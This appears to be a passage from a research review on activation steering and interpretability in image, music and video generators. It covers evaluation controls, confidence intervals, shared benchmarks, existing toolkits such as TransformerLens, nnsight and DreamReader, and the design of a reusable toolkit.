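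Choosing examples after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. A figure with four successful edits shows only that success is possible. Choosing examples before making the edits is less harmful but still limits what the results show. For their image-editing test, RIEBench, Surkov and colleagues examined up to 50 prompt pairs in each category and kept between 20 and 47. They dropped pairs if the generator had not drawn the relevant features or the segmentation model had not outlined them correctly. This treats all methods alike, but the results apply only to prompts that the generator already handles well.

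A fair comparison of two methods also requires edits of similar size. If method A raises the CLIP score by 0.04 at an LPIPS distance of 0.3, and method B raises it by 0.03 at a distance of 0.1, it is unclear which is better. A researcher should run each method at several strengths and compare their gains at the same distance. The alignment–preservation curve used for music makes this comparison across a range of preservation levels. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) also matches the number of trained parameters, and reports 30–36% more change in style than LoRA at comparable preservation of content.

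The strength of an edit must be chosen on examples separate from those used to test it. If an edit does nothing useful, but its scores at ten strengths vary independently around zero and follow a bell curve, the best score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. A researcher who reports the best strength for each image will therefore see an improvement even though the edit produced none.

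### What each control rules out

A score can rise for many reasons besides the one the researcher has in mind. Each of these controls rules out one of these other reasons.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same seed for the edited and unedited runs | The two runs started from different noise |
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Opposite direction | The push only causes damage, which the judge mistakes for the concept |
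| Same edit in the remaining layers | The chosen layers are no better than others |
| Vector computed after shuffling the labels, scaled to the same length | The procedure produces a working vector even from meaningless groups |
| Carefully written prompt | The user could have had the same result without access to activations |
| Prompts about unrelated concepts | The edit changes everything, not just its target |

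Yu and colleagues compared steering their circuit with steering a random set of the same number of components, using a push of the same size. With no style text in the prompt, CLAP classified 133 of 150 songs as the intended style when they steered the circuit, and 34 when they steered the random set. Guessing among the five styles would give about 30.

A random-direction control should push the activations by the same amount as the real intervention at every position, as in the language-model experiments of *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). Even then, it is a fairly weak control. In a layer with 1,280 numbers, a random direction's cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/√1280, or 0.03, so the push barely changes the activations along the directions in which they usually vary. A direction for another concept is a stricter control. When Xu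 and colleagues suppressed the SAE feature for a style, their suppression score was 53.8% on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Suppressing a feature for a different style gave 3.5% and 1.2%.

*Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (2025) compares steering with prompting, and the results depend on both the starting tracks and the prompts. When rock was turned into classical music, steering raised the CLAP score for "classical" by 0.108 and prompting raised it by 0.096. But the steered tracks started lower, at 0.070 against 0.089, and also ended slightly lower, at 0.179 against 0.185, so steering's apparent advantage comes from the starting tracks. When classical was turned into electronic music, steering had a clearly larger gain, 0.206 against 0.128, and listeners also preferred the steered tracks. The prompts followed a stock template from MusicGen's demonstration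 page, so a more careful prompt might have narrowed that gap.

An intervention can also fail by changing images that don't contain the target concept, and testing it only on images that do would miss this. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tried to blur only images that contained a chosen concept. An ordinary contrastive vector changed the images without the concept as much as those with it.

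Passing all these tests doesn't show that a direction is how the generator itself represents the concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared its vectors for "smile" and "anime" with those of an SAE-based method. Both methods can make these edits, but their vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine close to zero).

### How certain is a gain of 15 points?

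Using the same seeds with and without an edit shows how the edit changes each image. For example, a researcher might generate 100 images with and without a steering vector for "bicycle", and find that the vector adds a bicycle to 25 images, removes the bicycle from 10, and makes no difference to whether the other 65 contain one. Scoring each gain as +1, each loss as −1 and each unchanged image as 0 gives an average of (25 − 10) / 100 = 0.15, a net increase of 15 percentage points in the share of images with a bicycle.

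The variance of these values is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

variance = 0.35 − 0.15² = 0.3275

standard error = √(0.3275 / 100) ≈ 0.057

The 95% interval is the net gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 to 26 points. The vector probably helps, but the interval is consistent with either a small or a large effect.

Totals alone don't show how many images gained or lost a concept. For example, an edit might add a bicycle to 25 of 100 images and remove one from 10 others. If 30 images had a bicycle before the edit, 45 would have one afterwards. The totals would be the same if 16 images had gained a bicycle and one had lost it, but the standard error of the change would be 3.8 percentage points instead of 5.7. The edit would also be more dependable, since it would rarely remove an existing bicycle.

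Suppose a random direction of equal length adds a bicycle to 14 of the same images and removes one from 9. Its net gain is 5 points, so only 10 points of the bicycle vector's 15-point gain are specific to that vector. To estimate the uncertainty of this 10-point difference, the researcher has to compare the two edits seed by seed. It is better to test several random directions, because a single one may happen to be biased towards bicycles.

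The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Yu and colleagues' circuits produced the intended style in 133 of 150 songs, while a style prompt did so in 113. Treating the songs as independent gives an interval of about 5 to 22 percentage points for the difference. But the 150 songs use only 15 sets of lyrics, and songs with the same lyrics may succeed or fail together. It would be safer to average within each set of lyrics first and calculate the uncertainty from the 15 averages.

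### Shared benchmarks

RIEBench takes its prompts from PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images covering ten types of edit that *Direct Inversion* (2023) introduced to test image editors. In the test described earlier, SAE features mostly outperformed a simple steering baseline on RIEBench.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* used the same 296 prompt pairs for a stricter comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It tested nine SAE variants and a plain direction, the average activation in the edited region of the target image minus the average in the source image. Each method ran at several strengths, and the paper compared the gains in CLIP similarity at equal LPIPS distances. At a distance of 0.25, the SAE variants gained between 0.204 and 0.387, and the plain direction gained 0.319, with a 95% interval from 0.157 to 0.486. The paper concludes that this test doesn't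 distinguish between the SAE designs. The test also gives no clear sign that an SAE improves on the plain direction.

The two results are compatible because Surkov and colleagues transferred only selected features, while the later test transferred the whole difference between the two images' feature scores. The two tests also used different generators and layers.

Xu and colleagues built a larger benchmark with 1,000 cases, covering 100 changes of colour, material, texture, appearance or shape, such as turning a green dress red or opening a closed umbrella. Half of the prompts don't specify the attribute, and the other half name a conflicting one. Each edit may use only one SAE feature, applied inside the object's outline.

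To find the feature, the search method represents each one by the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly. SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, turns these patches into an average vector. The contrastive version of the search subtracts the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" and picks the feature whose average is closest to the result. With all 15 SAEs on each of three generators, this version gave larger gains than searching for "red dress" directly.

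The table compares this search with two references. The first regenerates the image from a rewritten prompt. The second is a difference vector, the object's average activation in the regenerated image minus its average in the original. Gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity to the requested change, and outside change is the LPIPS distance outside the object, both multiplied by 1,000. The SAE figures are averages over the 15 SAEs.

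| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: outside change | Nitro-1-PixArt: gain | Nitro-1-PixArt: outside change | SANA: gain | SANA: outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 | 39.3 | 421 |
| Difference vector | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 | 34.8 | 219 |
| One SAE feature | 30.6 | 160 | 19.9 | 52 | 28.4 | 239 |

On SANA-Sprint, the difference vector performs as well as the rewritten prompt and changes the rest of the picture less than half as much. Some of that advantage comes from the outline, which confines the vector's effect to the object, whereas a new prompt affects the whole image. The SAE feature achieves 69–82% of the difference vector's gain. It needs no second image, but anyone who can write the second prompt can compute the difference vector. Colours and textures were easier to change with one feature than shapes or states, such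 as whether an umbrella is open.

In this benchmark, SigLIP 2 selects the feature, chooses the best of ten strengths for each image, and scores the result. If it wrongly associates a feature with red dresses, it may also give the resulting picture a high score. The difference vector benefits from the same choice of strength, but the rewritten prompt gets only one attempt. Testing a random direction with the same ten attempts would show how much of the gains comes from picking the highest score.

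AxBench, a benchmark for language models, compares steering with prompting and directly penalises damage to the reply. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a language model scores each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 on the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The total is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a reply that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0 even though its ordinary average is 1.33. An image benchmark could combine scores for the concept, the preserved content and the picture quality in the same way, so that a broken picture could not score well by matching the text.

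## What do existing toolkits cover, and what would a reusable one need?

Shared benchmarks let researchers compare interventions, but each group still needs code that reads and edits activations in its own generator. People who study language models have libraries for this, which mostly use hooks. A hook is a function that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen part of the network and can store or replace that part's output.

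*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1. When three neurons were set to a fixed value while the model processed "The truth is the", it produced a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines in PyTorch, the framework most of these networks use, and three in the paper's own library, nnsight. The same kind of edit is harder in an image generator because the code must also select a denoising step, a guidance run and a region of the picture.

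### Libraries for language models

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created, gives the parts of different language models the same names, so one script can run on many of them. In its first two versions, developers had to rewrite every new architecture inside the library. A funding request on Manifund describes how much work this rewriting and checking took, and Larson (2026) admits in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models lagged behind the field.

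Version 3.0, released in April 2026, leaves each model's original code in place and adds an adapter that points the library to the model's attention layers, feed-forward layers and normalisation. It launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 launched with roughly two dozen model families. Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026 and is working on a tool that drafts new adapters automatically.

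TransformerLens remains a library for language models. In its *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, residual-stream activations have three dimensions (batch example, token position and vector width), none of which identifies a denoising step. The library also has adapters for Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, but its main verification suite can't test them because it assumes a transformer's layout.

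nnsight works with any PyTorch network and includes a wrapper for diffusers, a widely used library of diffusion models. Version 0.8.4 appeared in November 2026. It lets researchers read or change almost any internal value, but they have to know what each network calls its parts and write most methods themselves.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed nnsight to turn an experiment into a graph of operations, which researchers can save as a text file, share, or send to a server that runs the model. The graph can't contain loops, so an edit can't depend on anything the network computes from the edited activation. For example, a researcher who wants to change a bicycle at denoising step 5, using its outline in the finished picture, has to run the model once to get the outline and again to make the edit.

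*MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) is a library of ready-made steps built on nnsight. Each step declares the results it needs and produces, so Murano can find a missing input before a compute-heavy run begins. In August 2026, the group compared the documentation of eight systems for seven operations: recording, attribution (estimating each component's contribution to the output), patching, attention analysis, steering, SAE analysis and probing. Only Murano offered all seven directly. The comparison doesn't measure how well the systems work, and Murano supports only language models.

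The group also used Murano to repeat earlier experiments. In one, a direction for true and false statements closed 88% of a probability gap when added to false statements and 98% when subtracted from true ones, compared with 85% and 97% in the original study. Probe accuracies differed more, by up to 10.5 percentage points, so results can vary even though a shared library makes repetitions easier to write.

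Several libraries specialise in SAEs. The SAE functions once in TransformerLens are now in SAELens, which trains and analyses SAEs on language models. Prakash and colleagues list dictionary_learning, Overcomplete and Sparsify, which cover language or vision models, and note that text-to-image models have no equivalent. Training an SAE requires only a large set of vectors, so much of this code should work for generators once another program has collected the activations and recorded where each one came from.

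### Tools for pictures

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the conventions of TransformerLens to more than 75 vision and video transformers, almost all of them encoders, such as CLIP and V-JEPA. It can train SAEs and transcoders and comes with more than 80 trained SAEs. It also includes the image encoder of the generator Kandinsky, with an SAE that can steer the images Kandinsky generates.

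The group found that settings from language models may not suit vision. SAEs on the small version of GPT-2 use about 12 to 74 active features per token, while Prisma's ordinary SAEs on CLIP used more than 500 per image patch. Part of the difference may arise because CLIP splits an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens. If CLIP's active features were spread over 1,024 tokens, there would be about 25 per token, which is within GPT-2's range. A toolkit should therefore let researchers choose the number of active features for each kind of model.

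Generators mostly have separate tools for separate tasks. Patch Explorer, from 2025, lets users inspect and edit individual cross-attention heads in a diffusion model. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* is a website where users can strengthen SAE features with sliders and see how the picture changes. It covers SDXL Turbo, the full SDXL and FLUX Schnell. In the full SDXL, users can limit the change to a range of denoising steps.

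| Tool | Models | Main functions | Release or paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Language models | Recording, attribution, patching, attention analysis | Version 3.0, April 2026 |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch network | Reading and editing internal values, gradients | Version 0.8.4, November 2026 |
| Murano | Language models | All seven operations in its comparison | Paper, 2026 |
| SAELens | Language models | SAE training and analysis | In Murano's comparison, August 2026 |
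| Prisma | Vision and video encoders | Recording, ablation, SAE training, logit lens | Paper, April 2025 |
| Patch Explorer | Diffusion models | Patching of attention heads | Paper, 2025 |
| DreamReader | Text-to-image models with a U-Net | Patching, steering, stitching, SAE training | Paper, March 2026 |

### DreamReader

DreamReader comes closest to a general toolkit for image generators. Prakash and colleagues organised it into four workflows:

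- Localisation scales, removes or corrupts the output of chosen modules and ranks them by their effect on the picture.
- Steering computes directions and applies them at chosen places, steps and strengths.
- Stitching skips a module or trains a map from one module's activations to another's.
- The SAE workflow trains SAEs and then removes or scales their features.

DreamReader users describe an experiment in a configuration file. DreamReader records the model version, dataset, random seeds and intervention details, which makes the run easier for others to repeat.

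The toolkit also brings three operations from language models to image generators. The first, LoReFT, leaves the weights fixed and learns to edit activations along a few directions. With a single direction s of length 1, the edit is

h' = h + (w · h + b − s · h) s

Training sets s, w and b. The term w · h + b is the target for how far the activation should extend along s, and s · h is how far it extends now. In the earlier two-number example, h = (3, −1) and s = (0.6, 0.8), so s · h = 1. If the target is 3.5, LoReFT adds 2.5 times s, which gives (4.5, 1). Ordinary steering with a strength of 2.5 gives the same result here, but it adds 2.5 times s to every activation, whereas LoReFT calculates the amount separately for each one.

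Classifier-guided gradient steering trains a small nonlinear network f to recognise a concept from an activation. It then moves the activation in the direction that raises the network's score fastest:

h' = h + α ∇f(h)

This direction can differ from one activation to the next, which may help when a concept looks different in different pictures. As with any probe used for steering, the classifier shouldn't also be used to evaluate the result.

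The third operation converts activations from one module or model into those of another. If a_i and b_i are matching activations from the two, ridge regression finds the matrix W and offset c that minimise

Σ ‖W a_i + c − b_i‖² + λ‖W‖²

A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the converted vector is Wv.

### The two case studies

The first case study transferred a steering direction between two models. Prakash and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a copy fine-tuned with LoRA. They trained a small neural network to convert activations from the middle of the copy's U-Net into the original model's activations. Then they computed a direction in the copy from the prompts "a photo of a Black man" and "a photo of a man", converted it, and used it to steer the original model. A second direction made a child look sad.

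The evidence is a few example pictures. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original, so the direction might have worked just as well without conversion. The group did not report that comparison. Two models trained separately would be a better test. The converter was also nonlinear, so the offset no longer cancels automatically, and it is safer to convert the two activations first and then subtract.

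In the second case study, the group used LoReFT to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL Turbo. They trained it on about 1,000 pairs of prompts, one with spectacles and one without, then steered the cross-attention layers in one part of the U-Net at all four denoising steps. The table gives the results for two prompts.

| Prompt | Steered part | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of Jack Sparrow" | None | 0.3205 | – | – |
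| "A photo of Jack Sparrow" | Shrinking half, 24 layers | 0.3253 | 233.5 | 0.692 |
| "A photo of Jack Sparrow" | Middle, 10 layers | 0.3273 | 254.6 | 0.691 |
| "A photo of Jack Sparrow" | Expanding half, 36 layers | 0.2464 | 427.2 | 0.754 |
| "A photo of Simba" | None | 0.2697 | – | – |
| "A photo of Simba" | Shrinking half, 24 layers | 0.2549 | 233.5 | 0.692 |

Prakash and colleagues judged that steering the expanding half worked best for Jack Sparrow, although it lowered the CLIP score from 0.3205 to 0.2464. The prompt doesn't mention spectacles, so a successful edit can lower this score, but this fall of 0.074 is large compared with the 0.015 for the edit they judged best for Simba. The picture may have gained spectacles and lost much of its resemblance to Jack Sparrow.

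The other two measures, FID and LPIPS, aren't enough to settle this. Both are the same for the two prompts when the shrinking half is steered, so they were evidently computed over a whole set of pictures, not just the one in each row. They do suggest that steering the expanding half changed the pictures most, but that also meant steering the most layers. A better test would have asked a judge whether each picture shows spectacles and whether it still shows the right character. With only two prompts in the table, the difference between the best layers for Jack Sparrow and Simba could also be chance.

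Prakash and colleagues describe DreamReader as model-agnostic, but their paper leaves FLUX and similar models to future work. These models can't simply be added to a list of supported ones, because FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers like those in the spectacles test. Researchers have studied FLUX in separate projects. Shabalin and colleagues, for example, steered its images by adding SAE features to the activations.

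### An address for every activation

Murano writes the location of an activation as a short address. L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1 is the query vector of attention head 3 in layer 5, at the last token. A generator needs a longer address, such as:

backbone / block 8 / cross-attention output / seconds 4–8 / noise level 0.7 / run with the prompt

The address needs the extra parts because generators differ from language models. The prompt has its own encoder, so the address has to specify the network. Concepts occupy regions, so the address also needs a range of tokens. Seconds, or fractions of the picture's width and height, are more useful for this than token numbers, which change with the model and the resolution. In Stable Audio 3, for example, seconds 4 to 8 are roughly tokens 43 to 86. A moving object needs a separate outline for each moment.

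For models that denoise repeatedly, a toolkit also needs to record the noise level. The step number isn't enough, because the noise level at a given step depends on the total number of steps. If a flow-matching model takes evenly spaced steps, the noise level t is 0.79 after 6 of 28 steps but 0.88 after 6 of 50. Models also define noise differently. When image and noise have equal weight, the noise weight s_t is 0.5 in a flow-matching model and 0.71 in the diffusion model that Ho and Salimans used. Storing the ratio of image weight to noise weight, a_t / s_t, avoids this problem because it is 1 in both.

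The address also has to specify the guidance run, either with or without the prompt. Some programs process both runs as one batch, so a tool that edits the whole batch would change both. Others call the network twice per step, so a tool that counts calls would record 50 steps as 100. The choice of which runs to edit can change the effect fivefold, as the guidance formula showed.

### Adapters that can refuse

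Adapters would let researchers use the same address on different architectures. For PixArt-α, an adapter can translate "cross-attention output, block 8" into a module name. FLUX has no such module, so its adapter should return an error rather than edit the wrong place, and suggest the text keys and values of the joint attention layer instead. Most of Murano's operations similarly reject addresses they can't use.

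Each adapter also needs a test that the generator, with hooks attached but no edit, produces the same output from the same noise as it does without the toolkit. TransformerLens already checks its adapters against the original models. For a diffusion model, the test should cover the whole generation, since small numerical differences can grow from step to step.

### Judges, gradients and saved directions

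A language-model library can often measure an effect by the probability of a word, but a generator toolkit needs separate evaluators for pictures, sounds and proteins. Researchers should be able to replace those evaluators. The toolkit could also run the controls described earlier by default.

Some newer methods need gradients as well. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running the patched model:

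estimated effect = (replacement activation − current activation) · gradient of the score

If the difference between the activations is (3, 4) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), the estimate is their dot product, 3 × 0.2 + 4 × (−0.1) = 0.2. One backward pass gives the gradients for many places, while ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. The estimate relies on the score changing in proportion to the activation, so researchers should confirm the strongest results with real patches.

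Yamamoto and colleagues combined this method with their question-answering language model. The combination lets researchers name a visual attribute in ordinary words and estimate which components of the generator contribute to it. The group also used the language model to steer images towards chosen attributes. To support such methods, a toolkit has to pass gradients from one network to another.

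Researchers also need a way to share steering vectors and SAE features. A saved direction should come with the model's exact version, the direction's address in the model, its original length, the examples that produced it and a record of any processing of the model's weights. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted the weights on loading, while version 3.0 keeps the originals by default, so the same model can have different activations depending on the TransformerLens version.

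Makou and colleagues tried to steer a language model towards California with an SAE feature, and their results illustrate why the activation's original length matters. At a strength of 420, two of four answers contained broken or repeated word fragments, and at 2,000 all four were repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Nobody can transfer these strengths to another model without knowing how large its activations usually are.

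Surkov and colleagues took the features they reused in the full SDXL from a closely related model. A toolkit should therefore record the models on which each saved feature has been tested, and warn users who apply it to any other model.

### Storing one video takes 1.34 terabytes

A toolkit can't simply save every activation. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 has 32,760 tokens for the clips that Kneifl and colleagues studied. The calculation below assumes 40 blocks and activations of 5,120 numbers. These dimensions fit the model's size, because the attention and feed-forward layers would have roughly 350 million weights per block, or 14 billion in total. At two bytes per number, the residual stream after one block at one step takes

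32,760 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 335 MB

With 40 blocks, 50 denoising steps and two guidance runs, one video takes 4,000 times as much, or about 1.34 terabytes, not counting attention maps or the values inside each block.

| What is saved | One video | 200 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.34 TB | 268 TB |
| 1% of the tokens, all blocks, steps and runs | 13.4 GB | 2.7 TB |
| All tokens, one block, five steps, one run | 1.7 GB | 335 GB |
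| Average over tokens, all blocks, steps and runs | 41 MB | 8.2 GB |

Averaged activations take little space but can lose the concept, as they did for gravity in Wan. Researchers therefore have to decide which tokens to keep before the run starts, or save the prompt and starting noise to repeat the run later. Repeating a run uses computing time instead of storage, and different hardware may produce slightly different activations.

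Some methods don't require storing activations. To compute a contrastive vector, the toolkit can keep a running total for each group of prompts and discard each activation after adding it. To train an SAE, it can save activations for a random sample of tokens. Nnsight lets users do such calculations while the model runs and keep only the results.

A 30-second music track in Stable Audio 3 has about 324 tokens, roughly one hundredth as many as the video. With the same width, blocks, steps and guidance runs, saving everything would take about 13 GB.

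### One experiment on an image and a music model

The table sketches an experiment that could run on PixArt-α, an image generator, and Ace-Step, a music generator. Both have separate cross-attention layers. The experiment computes a contrastive vector, adds it at several strengths, and compares the increase in the concept with the change to the rest of the output.

| Part of the experiment | PixArt-α | Ace-Step | Can both use it? |
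|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pairs | "A harbour, in watercolour" and "a harbour" | "A jazz piece, with piano" and "a jazz piece" | Only the pattern |
| Vector | Difference between the group averages at each step | Same | Method yes, numbers no |
| Module | Cross-attention output | Same | Yes, through adapters |
| Layers | Found by swapping prompts | Layers 7 and 8, found the same way | Method yes, numbers no |
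| Tokens | Whole picture | Whole track | Yes |
| Guidance | Run with the prompt | Same | Yes |
| Strengths | −2 to 2 times the original vector | Same | Yes, but effects may differ |
| Test examples | 100 prompts, same noise with and without the edit | Same | Design only |
| Concept judge | Model that compares images with text | MuQ and CLAP | No |
| Measure of change | LPIPS | LPAPS | No |
| Controls | Random direction, other layers, better prompt | Same | Yes |

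Both models would produce the same kind of graph, but the scores would not be comparable between them. A gain of 0.05 from an image judge may represent a larger or smaller change in the concept than a gain of 0.05 from MuQ. One remedy is to calculate the normalised effect, as in the patching experiments, with the output from a well-written prompt as the reference for the full concept. The normalised effect does not capture damage to the rest of the output, so the measure of change is still needed.

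Other generators would need larger changes to this plan. FLUX needs a different module. MusicGen generates its tokens in order, so a position in the track replaces the noise level. A protein model without text prompts needs two groups of proteins instead of prompt pairs, and its judge would be a structure predictor or a laboratory test.

### One library or several?

Joseph and colleagues argue that vision needs specialised tools because its models differ from language models in their tokens, training and outputs. The judges are an even stronger reason to keep some parts separate, because protein researchers shouldn't have to install a singing classifier and few developers could maintain judges for both fields. A single large library may also fall behind new models, as TransformerLens did when its developers had to reimplement each one.

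But with separate libraries, people write the same code repeatedly. Adding a vector, keeping a running average and testing a random direction work the same way in image and music generators. Small differences between versions of this code can also make results hard to compare.

The best compromise is probably a small shared core with separate packages for images, music, video and proteins. The core would handle addresses, interventions, controls and saved directions, while the packages would supply adapters and judges. Nnsight could provide access to the activations, since it already works with any PyTorch network. Murano shows that this layered design is possible for language models. But its interface still depends on how nnsight works, so replacing nnsight would take considerable effort, and the shared core could have the same problem.

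There is little evidence on how much time such a toolkit would save. In Murano's three examples, the core code has 10 to 17 statements, compared with 14 to 35 in versions written directly with other libraries. Makou and colleagues point out that these counts don't measure usability, and they didn't test whether people worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

### Closed models

No toolkit can read activations that a developer keeps private. Many commercial generators accept a prompt and return only a picture, song or video. Researchers can test how such a system responds to different prompts, but they can't probe its layers or add a steering vector. Most detailed findings therefore come from open models, which may work differently from commercial ones.

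Even open models can be too large for many research groups. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied language models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even though much better open models were available. They suggest that the cost and difficulty of running the better models were part of the reason.

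Their National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) addresses this problem by running large models on shared servers. Researchers send an experiment and receive the values they asked to save, without loading the model themselves. A company could offer similar access to a closed generator while keeping the weights on its own computers. It might still refuse, because internal access could help outsiders copy the model or switch off its safeguards. Prakash and colleagues warn that the tools researchers use to find and reduce harmful behaviour could also help someone strengthen it.
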